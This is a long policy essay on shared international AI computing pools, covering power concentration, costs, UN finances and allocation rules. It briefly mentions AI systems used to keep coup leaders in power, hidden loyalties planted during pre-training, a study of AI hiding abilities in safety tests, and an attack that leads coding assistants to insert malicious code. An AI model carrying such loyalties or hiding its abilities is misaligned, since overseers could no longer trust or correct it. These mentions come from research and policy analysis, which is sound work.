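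Caplan thinks such regimes have trouble with succession. To last, they need future leaders who believe in the system, which means shielding them from foreign ideas. But a country that cuts itself off falls behind freer rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders without falling behind. A 2008 post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy adds that nobody could overthrow such a regime from outside, the way the Allies did in Germany, and that its subjects would have no free society to compare it with. Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, objects that people harmed by a world government could not move to another country.

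Caplan warns that people might create a world government to prevent some exaggerated disaster, when "unification itself is the greater threat". He estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He admits that the estimate involves guesswork, and says he has never lost a night's sleep over crusades against global dangers ending in totalitarianism (Econlib, 2008). Sastry and colleagues cite him for the possibility that an oppressive government could take over a single organisation that controlled AI.

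Forethought's note on AGI and world government explains how a frontier laboratory might become a world government, though a pool of compute is far from one because it can't tax or imprison people. The laboratory's board would decide whom the AGI obeyed. If the AGI rapidly improved itself, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army or disarm other countries before they could respond. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government could take it over first. A coalition of governments would have more military power, might control the whole chip supply chain, and would face fewer outsiders able to threaten it.

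This would happen only if progress was very fast, continued for a long time and stayed inside the project, and according to the note, nobody knows whether it would. With slower progress, members could renegotiate the terms or leave. Leaving would be a real option only if they could still get comparable AI elsewhere, which they could do after leaving a small shared pool but not after leaving a monopoly.

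AI could also solve Caplan's problem of succession. Davidson and colleagues suggest that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by using AI systems that kept pursuing the leaders' goals. A regime that relied on such systems would not need to raise a new generation of believers.

### What supporters of a joint body reply

Supporters can point out that AI is already concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models in their own software, so a failure at one of them could disrupt many firms at once. A public pool with 10% of the world's compute would be smaller than the average share of the five largest owners, about 14%, and would add another centre of power.

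This does not justify replacing the companies, because five owners that compete for customers are still safer than one owner without competitors. Sastry and colleagues also noted in 2024 that the existing providers did not seem to use their position for political ends, though they might in future.

Like MacAskill, supporters also count on member governments to check each other. Joint investment might also build trust between them. Sastry and colleagues suggest that the more a country puts into a shared project, the less likely it is to be hiding another project of similar size.

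How well mutual suspicion among the members prevents abuse depends on what they could do about a violation. A government with its own chip industry or a strong army can threaten consequences. One that depends on the project for all its advanced AI can protest, but might lose access if it does. Mutual suspicion also gives less protection to countries outside the project, since the members might agree to dominate everyone else.

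The strongest reply is that dispersal has dangers of its own. Suppose there were five laboratories instead of one, each with twenty directors over the years, and each director had the same 2% chance of being a bad one. The chance of at least one bad director would rise from 33% to about 87%. This would matter fairly little if the other four laboratories could always restrain the fifth. But if one laboratory released a model that helped someone start a pandemic, the others could not undo the damage, so each additional laboratory would add to the risk.

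The better arrangement therefore depends on the kind of harm. Spreading computing power out protects better against a takeover, which requires an advantage over everyone else, while concentrating it protects better against disasters that one careless developer could cause alone, provided the developer that holds it is careful. Experts take both kinds of harm seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 of them, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm were above 10% both for power centralisation and for weapons and cyberattacks, even assuming pragmatic measures to reduce the risks.

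### Several developers and several pools

People who want to keep capability dispersed may still want AI development regulated. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a government could require strong security at every AGI project, and that developers could need a central body's approval before training much more capable models. That body could veto development but would not own the machines or the models.

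One developer might still pull far ahead. To limit its lead, governments could require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. But if it sold weights, more organisations would have to protect them from theft.

Rising costs do not necessarily rule out several developers. Hadshar and Davidson calculate that if revenue from AGI were more than twice the cost of training it, two developers could split the revenue equally and both cover their costs.

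They also describe a compromise in which a central project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Several companies would then adapt and sell its models. This would avoid paying for the same training repeatedly and keep some competition. But the central project would still decide which models existed, and a hidden loyalty inserted during pre-training might survive in every company's version.

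Public computing power can also be divided among several pools. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) favours competition between public, private and open-source AI, along with public infrastructure that would make governments and citizens less dependent on companies. With several regional pools, a researcher refused by one could apply to another, if their rules allowed it. But small pools would do little to restrain a frontier laboratory, and larger ones would be expensive. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster in 2028 will cost $20.6 billion, so three regions that each built one would together pay about $62 billion.

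### Open global investment

Bostrom proposes "open global investment", in which one or more companies would develop AGI and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Some of their data centres would be abroad to make seizure harder, and no foreign country could own more than perhaps 20% of a company.

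This is close to the present system, which Bostrom considers an advantage. Companies could begin without a new treaty or enormous public budgets and could rely on established property law. Foreign governments that owned shares would have less reason to sabotage the project or race against it. He accepts that a UN-run project could be more inclusive, but doubts that those who now hold power would support it or that it could move fast enough to compete.

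Bostrom compares the fairness of different arrangements using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates 0.96 for a nationalised American project in which all Americans had equal stakes, and 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. Open investment therefore distributes stakes slightly more equally than nationalisation, but no more equally than some international projects. By the same method, a project with equal stakes for everyone in MacAskill's nine founding countries would score about 0.91, and one with equal stakes for everyone in the world would score 0.

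Wide ownership also doesn't guarantee wide control. Bostrom's example includes ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000. If one share in every thousand were special, the holders of those shares would have just over half the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be widely spread too, but a company's founders would have an obvious reason to prefer the special shares.

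Bostrom takes no position on whether his proposal should involve one company or several. Having several would divide capability among them. If there were only one, governments might waive competition law for it and restrict its rivals' access to chips. Investors around the world would share the profits, but the company's chief executive would still run the only frontier project. Bostrom expects the government and the company to check each other, which would work only as long as the government could still overrule a company with much better AI than its own.

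## Could an international body obtain and run the machines?

Each of these bodies would need a seller willing to supply its chips and members willing to keep paying for them. Guterres wants $3 billion for the Global Fund for AI, which would also have to pay for teachers and data. The number of machines the full $3 billion could buy is therefore an upper limit on what the fund could buy with that money.

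### What $3 billion would buy

Builders usually price AI data centres by the electrical power they can use. In June 2026 Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles AI servers, put the cost of a one-gigawatt site with NVIDIA's newest chips at up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports estimates of $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from NVIDIA.

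At Foxconn's price of $47 million per megawatt, the whole $3 billion fund would buy about 64 megawatts. The other estimates give between 50 and 86. Colossus 2, the largest operating site in September 2026, had 946 megawatts for its computing hardware, so the fund would buy about a fifteenth of one company's site. The fund would also equal about 0.4% of the $770 billion that the UN panel projected the large cloud companies would spend in 2026.

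But 64 megawatts is a lot by most governments' standards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would have the capacity of 1.4 million H100s. With the same capacity per megawatt, the 64-megawatt site would have the equivalent of about 95,000 H100s, more than the known AI clusters of all the G7 countries except the United States had in October 2025. If the 92 least developed, landlocked and small island countries shared the site equally, each could use the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s, which is plenty for adapting existing models.

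### The cost of keeping it

Electricity is a fairly small part of the cost. Foxconn expects electricity for a gigawatt site to cost $1.3 billion a year, or $83 million for 64 megawatts. Epoch AI assumes a lower American industrial price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that the hardware draws 71% of its maximum power on average, plus 14% for cooling and other overheads. The bill would then be about $38 million a year.

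Replacing the chips costs far more. Foxconn's gigawatt site holds up to 3,557 racks, or cabinets of connected servers, at roughly $9.1 million each. At that ratio, the 64-megawatt site would need 227 racks, which would cost about $2.1 billion. If the racks last five years, the body would have to set aside about $410 million a year to replace them.

Staff costs depend on what the body does. A hundred technicians at $150,000 each would cost $15 million a year, whereas the European CERN for AI proposal allows €1.5 billion a year for a laboratory of 3,000 people.

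| | Pool built with $3 billion | One-gigawatt pool |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 64 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
| Cost to build | $3 billion | $47 billion |
| Racks | 227 | 3,557 |
| Electricity per year, at Foxconn's figure | $83 million | $1.3 billion |
| Saving for new racks every five years, per year | $410 million | $6.5 billion |
| All costs per year, in Epoch AI's model | $540 million | $8.5 billion |

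The last row is an independent estimate by Epoch AI, not the sum of the other rows. It spreads the cost of the chips and buildings over their working lives, then adds electricity, upkeep, wages, taxes and the cost of capital. The estimate is for a typical American site owned by a large cloud company, so a public body building its first data centre would probably pay more.

The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the chips last. Epoch AI's yearly figure for a gigawatt rises to about $13 billion if the computing hardware lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. An old chip usually still works, but newer ones do more with the same electricity, so a company competing for customers has to replace it early. A body that helps universities adapt small models could keep its chips for seven years. Its 64 megawatts would then cost about $450 million a year, compared with $830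 million if the chips lasted three years. A frontier laboratory would have to pay closer to the higher rate.

### A pool that could train frontier AI

A gigawatt would roughly match today's largest sites, but it may soon be too small. In November 2025, Epoch AI calculated that on past trends the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Microsoft's Fairwater site, which should eventually have twice that capacity, will cost more than $100 billion. At that rate, a cluster big enough for the training run would cost at least $50 billion, more than twice what Abecassis and colleagues projected for the leading cluster in 2028. Twenty countries splitting the cost equally would each pay at least $2.5 billion before electricity.

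The sites that Epoch AI tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, though some of these figures rely on dates that companies have only projected. Epoch AI also reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months. If that continued, a gigawatt site that matched the record when construction began and took two years to build would open at about a fifth of the size of the new record.

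Renting would lower the initial cost considerably, because the body would pay for the months a training run takes rather than for a data centre that lasts years. At Epoch AI's figure for the yearly cost, $3 billion would pay for a gigawatt of computing capacity for about four months. That might be enough for one very large training run, although the owner would charge extra to make a profit. The body would also need machines for experiments before the run and for serving users afterwards. It would end up with a model but no computers, and its next model would probably cost more.

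Companies can also borrow against the revenue that lenders expect AI to bring in. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months, and they can borrow the difference. A public pool that gives machine time away has no revenue to borrow against, so its members would have to pay in advance or guarantee the loans.

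### The UN's finances

The UN's recent finances give little reason for confidence in such guarantees. All members owe dues to its regular budget, which pays for the Secretariat and its programmes. The General Assembly approved $3.45 billion for 2026, $270 million less than for 2025, along with a cut of almost 19% in staff posts, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) reported that Guterres has proposed $3.3 billion for 2027 and that the Secretariat has already lost 3,116 posts.

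Running the 64-megawatt pool for a year would cost a little under a sixth of the UN's 2026 budget. Building a gigawatt pool would cost nearly fourteen times that budget. The money could come from outside the budget, since the Global Fund would rely on voluntary contributions and specialised agencies collect their own dues. But the same governments would be paying, and they have just told the UN to shrink.

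Some UN members also pay their dues late. Members owed nearly $1.6 billion in December 2025 (Mishra, 2025). By May 2026 they owed $2.8 billion, including $2.04 billion from the United States and $429 million from China. Officials warned that cash would last only until mid-August (United Nations, 2026).

The United States paid $725 million in September, enough to keep its vote in the General Assembly. It still owed $1.312 billion to the regular budget, and an American official had said that any payments would depend on continued UN reform, according to Arab News' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026). In October an Indian delegate said that unpaid dues to the regular budget were $1.46 billion, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier, and that one member owed more than 90% of the arrears. The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026*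 (2026) notes that the United States is the largest contributor, at 22% of the regular budget.

The General Assembly has fixed one cause of the UN's cash shortage. Until June 2026, the UN had to return unspent money to its members even if they had never paid it in, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). Ending that rule eases the shortage but does not make members pay on time.

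Late payment would hurt a computing pool more than an office. An office can leave a post empty for three months and fill it later, but chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them. If the body couldn't pay its electricity bill, its 227 racks would lose about $34 million in value for each month they stood idle. The body could protect itself by collecting the running costs before buying anything. Setting aside money for five years of electricity at Foxconn's figure would reduce the site from 64 megawatts to about 56.

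### The computing the UN already runs

The UN has some experience of shared computing. The UN, UNDP and the World Health Organization founded the United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC) in 1971 to save money by buying and running technology together. It now has more than 100 clients and operates from Geneva, Valencia, Rome, Brindisi and New York, according to WIPO's *IOD GRC Opinion* (2026), an internal review by the UN's intellectual property agency. Clients pay for what they use, at rates that cover UNICC's costs. A committee of partner organisations, usually represented by their heads of information technology, meets twice a year and agrees the rates.

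UNICC has its own private cloud, which it promotes in *The Benefits of Private Cloud Computing Environment* as a way to protect sensitive data and depend less on particular suppliers. A separate UN data centre in Brindisi serves field missions. Caputo (2025) reported in *UNGSC’s Modular Technology Centre Renews Uptime Institute Tier III Ready Designation* that the centre renewed an industry designation for reliability in October 2025.

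UNICC's AI work is much smaller in scale than the proposed pools. *UNICC Supercomputing & AI Hub* (Galati, 2024) lists a chatbot for personnel questions, software that sorts incident reports and a platform for analysing evidence. When clients need a supercomputer, UNICC helps them use outside facilities. It works out how much capacity they need, transfers their data securely, manages the contracts and reviews their usage.

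This prepares UNICC well to hand out credits or rented machine time, and it could probably start fairly quickly. UNICC would need a subsidy, because researchers in the poorest countries could not pay rates that cover the full cost. It is much less prepared to run thousands of racks that must work together for months. A UN body that wanted its own 64-megawatt site would probably hire a commercial operator, at least at first.

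### Who could refuse

A public body with enough money could still fail to get chips, because NVIDIA has no duty to sell to it. An order for 227 racks would probably cause little trouble, since it is about 6% of what a one-gigawatt site needs and NVIDIA would gain some goodwill. A compute reserve that tried to buy most of the new chips would be competing with NVIDIA's largest customers, who would object and could offer to pay more.

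UN agencies have access to the people who make these decisions. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which brings heads of state together with executives such as Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Andy Jassy of Amazon. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Members might be willing to donate computing time, but the commission cannot require it.

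Governments can also stop a sale that the chipmaker wants to make. Export controls require a seller to obtain a licence before sending certain goods abroad. Since 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to advanced AI chips, and its rules can cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Such controls can also apply to countries that are not rivals. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have restricted chip sales to most countries, but the Trump administration dropped it that May.

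These controls would cause more difficulty for a UN pool than for a coalition of American allies. For example, the United States might offer to license a site in Geneva on condition that nobody in China or Russia could use it. A coalition that included neither country could agree at once, but a UN programme would have to exclude two UN members, including China, the second-largest holder of compute.

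The body could buy Chinese chips, but it would get less computing power for its money. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that data centres are much more cost-efficient in the United States than in China. It also finds that unrestricted access to NVIDIA's H200 chip would nearly close the gap in raw performance, which suggests that the shortage of good chips explains much of China's disadvantage. China would have to supply the body while its own companies were short of hardware. The body would also depend on Beijing instead of Washington.

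The host state has to provide land and a connection to the electricity grid. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site draws about as much power as a million American homes, so local people might reasonably ask why a foreign laboratory should get that power. Even 64 megawatts would be a heavy load for a country with an unreliable grid. The machines would therefore probably be in richer countries, and researchers elsewhere would use them over the internet. Guterres has also called for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030, which would narrow the choice of sites for a UN pool. A host state could also seize the machines after approving the site.

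### What the main powers want

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, brought all 193 UN members together with companies, researchers and civil society. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. The governments' ranking suggests some demand for shared computing, though some may have meant training courses.

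The United States took part only at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House technology adviser, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Roberto Viola, speaking for the European Union, emphasised a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Both positions leave room for a modest pool but give it little support.

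The United States has put more effort into a group of its own. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. After a summit in June 2026, it had 24 signatories, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands. Taiwan endorsed its principles separately. Its declaration is not binding and does not create a shared pool, but it shows that the countries in the chip supply chain will work together under American leadership.

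On July 16, ten days after the Geneva dialogue opened, China presented its own organisation. In Shanghai, 29 states signed a treaty to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). WAICO is outside the UN system, and its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). President Xi Jinping described it as an answer to the call of the global South. Guterres attended and called it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

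WAICO's founding does not appear to have included any offer of chips or machine time. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. China's economic planning agency also released an action plan for international cooperation at the Shanghai conference, covering eight areas including computing. China could use that plan to offer WAICO's members computing time later, most easily by letting them use data centres in China.

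China is also still working through the UN. It is one of more than 20 countries that have agreed to contribute to a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building, according to *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Karim, 2026). A poor country might get training from both this network and WAICO but very little computing power from either.

### Speed and vetoes

The founders could create a UN fund or programme, write a treaty or form a looser coalition. Recent examples give a rough idea of how long each would take.

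| Route | Recent example | Who could formally block it | Who could block it in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN fund or programme | More than two years after the Global Digital Compact, the Global Fund has no announced contributions | General Assembly members, by voting against it | Donors and states that control chip exports |
| Treaty body | WAICO took a year from proposal to signature | No single state at the founding, since others can sign without it; the treaty's voting rules apply afterwards | Any state whose money or chips it needs |
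| Coalition outside the UN | Pax Silica had 24 signatories about six months after its launch | Founders, to the extent that their agreement allows | Its largest member, especially if that member supplies the chips |

The comparison understates how long the two faster routes would take. Pax Silica grew quickly partly because its signatories committed to little, and a coalition that asked each member for $2.5 billion would take longer. WAICO's members have signed a treaty, but a signature does not give the organisation staff or data centres. A new specialised agency would probably be slower than WAICO, because it would need both its own treaty and an agreement with the UN. An existing agency could begin sooner if its members voted to give it the task.

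If a General Assembly majority created a pool against American wishes, the United States could still refuse to contribute and deny export licences for the chips. It would have little reason to do so if the pool were only a few hundred million dollars' worth of rented machine time, and a UN fund could spread its contracts over several countries in case it did. A gigawatt pool would need too many American chips for the United States to ignore. Such a pool would probably have to include the United States as a founder, and the United States might well insist on excluding China in return for its support.

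## Who would get the computing time, and would it do good?

Even if the pool were small enough for the US government to tolerate, its managers would still have to turn some applicants away or find enough of them to keep the machines busy. The UN plan's technical panels and steering committee would need some agreement on what counts as a good use, and a rule for choosing between good uses.

### What counts as beneficial

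Member states disagree about what the general good is, and they would probably disagree about individual projects too. A model that detects outbreaks from clinic records and phone data helps doctors act early. But a government that depends on tourism may prefer to hide an outbreak, and another may want to use the same model to track its critics. People abroad may see a language model for a minority people as an education project, while the government at home may see it as support for separatism.

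A committee of member states would find it hard to overrule one of its members on such questions. It would probably come to favour projects that offend nobody, which are not always the most useful.

### Six rules and four applicants

Suppose the pool has 1,000 units of computing time and four teams want 1,500 between them. A health institute in a middle-income country wants 500 for a disease-surveillance model. A university in a very poor country wants 100 for a model of a language with two million speakers. A security company in a rich country wants 600 for a tool that finds flaws in hospital software. Criminals could also use this tool to break in. A charity in another rich country wants 300 for an experiment on whether AI systems hide their abilities during safety tests.

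Four of the rules rank the applicants, who then receive computing time in that order until it runs out. Expert reviewers put the disease model first, then the safety experiment, the cyber tool and the language model. Ranking by need puts the language team first and the company last. In an auction, the company bids the most, followed by the charity, which has a wealthy donor, and then the health institute. The fourth ranking follows the priorities of the largest funder, a government that worries most about hackers and then about pandemics.

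Under equal national shares, each team starts with 250 units, but the language team needs only 100, so the other three split its other 150. For the lottery, the table shows each team's average over every possible drawing order.

| Rule | Disease model | Language model | Cyber tool | Safety experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units requested | 500 | 100 | 600 | 300 |
| Expert review | 500 | 0 | 200 | 300 |
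| Need | 500 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Equal national shares | 300 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Lottery, on average | 317 | 67 | 417 | 200 |
| Price | 100 | 0 | 600 | 300 |
| Funder's priorities | 400 | 0 | 600 | 0 |

The language team asked for the least but gets nothing under three of the six rules. A partial award can be useless, since a model a third of the way through its training may not work. If the reviewers funded only whole projects, they would skip the company and give the language team its 100 units, leaving 100 unused.

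Expert review picks work that is likely to succeed, but it also tends to favour people who have succeeded before. India's programme requires researchers to have an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with at least five citations each) or an equivalent record, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026). Ranking by need reaches people the market leaves out, but gives every applicant a reason to exaggerate their need. An auction would allocate time much as the market already does. Equal national shares might pass most easily in the General Assembly, but each of the 193 members would get about five units, too few for any of these projects.

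A lottery is quick and hard to rig, and some research funders already draw lots among proposals of similar quality. But a simple lottery rewards teams for asking for more than they need. If the language team had asked for 200 units, its average allocation would have risen from 67 to 125 units.

Real programmes mix these rules. For AI projects in 2024, EuroHPC JU, the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, had two experts read each proposal without ranking it against the others. Proposals above a threshold got a fixed amount of computing time, first come, first served. EuroHPC JU aimed to decide within a month, which helps all applicants, especially teams with staff who can write applications quickly.

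Funders can favor the work they consider a priority by charging less for it. India pays the whole computing bill for teams that train large general-purpose models and 40% of it for other work, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

Whoever writes the rule therefore has considerable power over the result. In Ostrom's account of lasting commons, which Garrido-Merchán applies to AI, most of the people affected by the rules can help change them, and what users take depends partly on what they contribute. Both conditions would be hard for a UN pool to meet, because governments would write the rules while most users would be researchers, and the poorest users could not pay. Those users could contribute in other ways, for example by sharing the datasets and models they make.

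### When an approved user could do harm

In the example, computing time is scarce only because of the security company's request. The other three teams want 900 units in total, so without the company the pool could meet their requests in full and have 100 units left. Whether to admit the cyber tool therefore matters more here than how to rank the applicants.

Rejecting the project would leave hospitals with software flaws that criminals may find anyway. The committee could instead approve it on condition that the company keeps the tool private and reports each flaw only to the people who maintain the software. This would work only if the company keeps its word or the pool's operators can monitor its users.

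Public pools already face this choice. In the United States, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used public computing time to build MalInstructCoder, which tests whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code while their output looks normal. *NAIRR at 2 years*, the National Science Foundation's account of the programme it leads, presents the work as a success. That seems reasonable, because developers can't defend against an attack they don't know about, but describing a working attack also helps anyone who wants to copy it.

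A committee also can't safely approve small requests without review. Sastry and colleagues point out that some narrow models with dangerous capabilities need very little compute, which limits how well AI can be controlled through compute. India automatically approves requests below 5,000 chip-hours, according to the Takshashila Institution. That is equivalent to running about seven chips for a month, which is far too little to build a leading chatbot but possibly enough to adapt an existing model for a harmful purpose.

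Ostrom's principles recommend penalties that rise with the seriousness of the offence. The pool's managers could cut a careless team's next award and ban a malicious team. Neither penalty would help much if a team's first offence were to release a dangerous model.

### Queues in some pools, idle chips in another

The United States opened its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in 2024, using machines, models and data from federal agencies and companies. The first awards, announced that May, went to 35 projects (U.S. Department of Energy, *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*, 2024). The head of the National Science Foundation said reviewers had judged 50 projects favourably but there were not enough resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

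By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 projects. NSF is setting up an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to turn the pilot into permanent infrastructure. NSF reports the programme's size in projects and partners rather than chips, which makes it hard to compare with other pools.

EuroHPC is larger and older. Between December 2021 and January 2026 it awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, according to Axner (2026). A node is one computer in a cluster and may contain several chips. The average award was about 62,000 node-hours, or seven nodes running for a year. The machines cost about €1.2 billion to buy, and the EU paid a little under half of that. Three newer systems were due to add 27,104 chips.

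Europe's AI Factories are centres that combine AI supercomputers with training and advice. EuroHPC JU (2026) counted 19 of them in July, along with 13 smaller "antennas" that help local firms use them. The largest awards exceed 50,000 chip-hours, and small firms and start-ups pay nothing, according to Bayern Innovativ, a Bavarian innovation agency. Many of these centres are still waiting for their new machines. The one in Poznań, Poland, started in 2025, but EuroHPC approved the call for tenders for its supercomputer only in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Documents*. The far larger gigafactories are at an earlier stage, and reports of their number have ranged from two to seven.

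India has had the opposite problem, with many of its chips going unused. Its programme, the IndiaAI Mission, had arranged access to 38,231 chips by March 2026, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Private companies own the chips, and approved users pay a subsidised rate of about ₹65 (roughly 70 US cents) an hour. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, found in February that the programme's portal had just over 300 users and that only 15,114 chips were in use.

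Actual use may have been lower still. The personal website veda.ng cites an Economic Times report, based on a letter to the suppliers, that companies had committed 33,099 chips, of which the programme had assigned 12,638 (38%) and users were running 7,418 (22%). The Takshashila figure is also about 38% of the total, so it may include chips that were assigned but not running.

By August the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, as ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports. That would keep the whole pool busy for about ten days. The total evidently leaves out the largest awards, because one company, Sarvam AI, reportedly got 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million chip-hours if they ran around the clock.

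In October an official said there was "not enough uptake" in India, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government therefore plans to encourage suppliers to sell time abroad. It also plans to add 10,000 chips and buy five years of time on them in advance. Buying every hour would cost between ₹25 billion and ₹74 billion, based on the example prices the official gave for two types of chip. The whole Mission's budget is ₹104 billion. Suppliers have so far carried most of the risk that chips sit idle, and this purchase would move much of it to taxpayers.

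Yet Indian teams submitted more than 500 proposals for one part of the scheme, which supports building large general-purpose models, and the government initially selected 12, according to PIB, its press office. Price probably explains part of the difference. Those teams paid little or nothing for their computing time, like the small firms in Europe, while other Indian users paid about 60% of the cost. People will apply for almost anything valuable that is free, so the number of proposals shows that applicants want computing time but not that they will use it well. The Takshashila Institution blames paperwork for the idle chips, which could also be right.

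The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) is the closest to an international pool for poorer countries. Switzerland launched it in January 2024 with its technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne and partners including Data Science Africa. ICAIN arranges access to existing supercomputers, so it does not need to buy a large pool of its own. There seem to be few public data on its applicants and results, so it is hard to say whether the model would work on a larger scale.

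A $3 billion UN pool would have the equivalent of about 95,000 H100s, more than twice as many chips as India's pool. The UN would have to find users for them in countries with far fewer AI researchers than India.

### Who got the time and what they made

Government bodies can end up as the largest group of users of a public pool. When India had approved 190 projects, 78 belonged to government entities and 46 to start-ups and other small firms. Some of the government projects may serve the public very well, but their number shows why the people running a pool have to decide early whether ministries compete with universities for the same chips.

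The American programme spread its awards more widely, supporting more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students across all 50 states in its first two years. One team is training a model to identify pests, weeds and plant diseases from 134 million captioned images, a project similar to the cassava model that a university in Malawi could not afford. Another is developing software to plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer. Most people would consider these good uses of public computers, but the funder chose which examples to present.

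India can point to finished products, including Sarvam AI's models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (weights), a speech model from Gnani.AI and multilingual models from the BharatGen project. The government also reports 62 prototypes and 20 AI tools in public offices, but these came from hackathons and innovation contests, so they are weak evidence of what the subsidised chips achieved. In Europe, an evaluation quoted by the Council of the EU found EuroHPC "particularly effective" at building supercomputers and giving people access to them. Neither the Indian products nor the European evaluation shows whether the research was worth the cost.

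To find that out, someone would have to compare successful applicants with similar ones who were refused, and none of these accounts does so. The teams that won time may have been good enough to get chips elsewhere. Researchers at Interface, a European think tank, use the term "additionality" for whether public computing creates something new or pays for work that would have happened anyway. They studied it in Poland for *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026), but neither Polish AI Factory was running yet, so their ten interviews mostly record what people expected.

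The programmes could test fairly cheaply whether their computing time does good. EuroHPC's first-come rule may exclude some proposals that passed the threshold but arrived too late, and these would make a natural comparison group. A lottery among good proposals would be better, because winners and losers would differ only by chance. The pool's operators could then follow both groups for three years and count the models, papers and public services each produced.

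### Skilled people and data

A common objection to any public pool is that chips sit idle without people who can use them and data to train on, and the UN's Advisory Body conceded this. The language team in the example can't use its 100 units until someone has recorded and transcribed enough speech. Even Polish, with around 40 million speakers, has limited text for training, according to Interface.

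Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that the mission wrongly puts computing power ahead of data. Computing power takes more than 40% of the mission's budget, although competition between chip companies makes it cheaper every year without Indian help. No similar competition will produce good data in India's many languages. On this view, subsidizing chips mostly gets India computing power a few years sooner.

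A few years can matter a lot in this field, and a student who needs a chip for a doctorate can't wait for prices to fall. Sahdev's argument is stronger against buying chips than against renting them, since a programme that rents can benefit whenever prices fall. The argument also doesn't settle how to divide the money between recordings and computing, since a team with excellent recordings still can't train a model without a computer.

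Supporters reply that people learn by using the machines, and that a pool can provide teachers and data alongside them. Existing programmes do some of this. The American one supports courses as well as research, and India has put 7,541 datasets on a shared platform. The five Polish start-ups interviewed valued local human support and access to data as highly as free machine time. That is a small sample, but teams in poorer countries would probably need at least as much help.

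The computers do not need to be near the people who use them. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, found that AI Factories tend to be built where energy is cheap and there is already a supercomputer. It considers this sensible as long as researchers elsewhere can easily use them over the internet. A UN pool could also keep its chips in a few places and have teachers in many. Recruiting the teachers would probably be harder than getting the chips.

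The pool would also have to offer computing time in amounts and for periods that suit its users. A company with a working product needs a few chips every day for years, while a typical research award provides many chips for a few months. Interface's *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025) found that the first AI Factories were suited to research on medium-sized models but were not enough to boost commercial AI across the EU.

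### Computing time or cash

Even a team with staff and data might prefer money. Cash would let the language team pay transcribers this year and rent chips next year, without queuing for an approved machine. Money presumably also explains some of small firms' interest in supercomputing schemes. FFplus, a European scheme for firms that want to try generative AI on supercomputers, received its maximum of 250 proposals in less than 24 hours, according to CESGA, a Spanish supercomputing centre. EXCELLERAT's *Open Calls and Funding* lists an earlier call, apparently from the same scheme, that offered up to €300,000 for each study.

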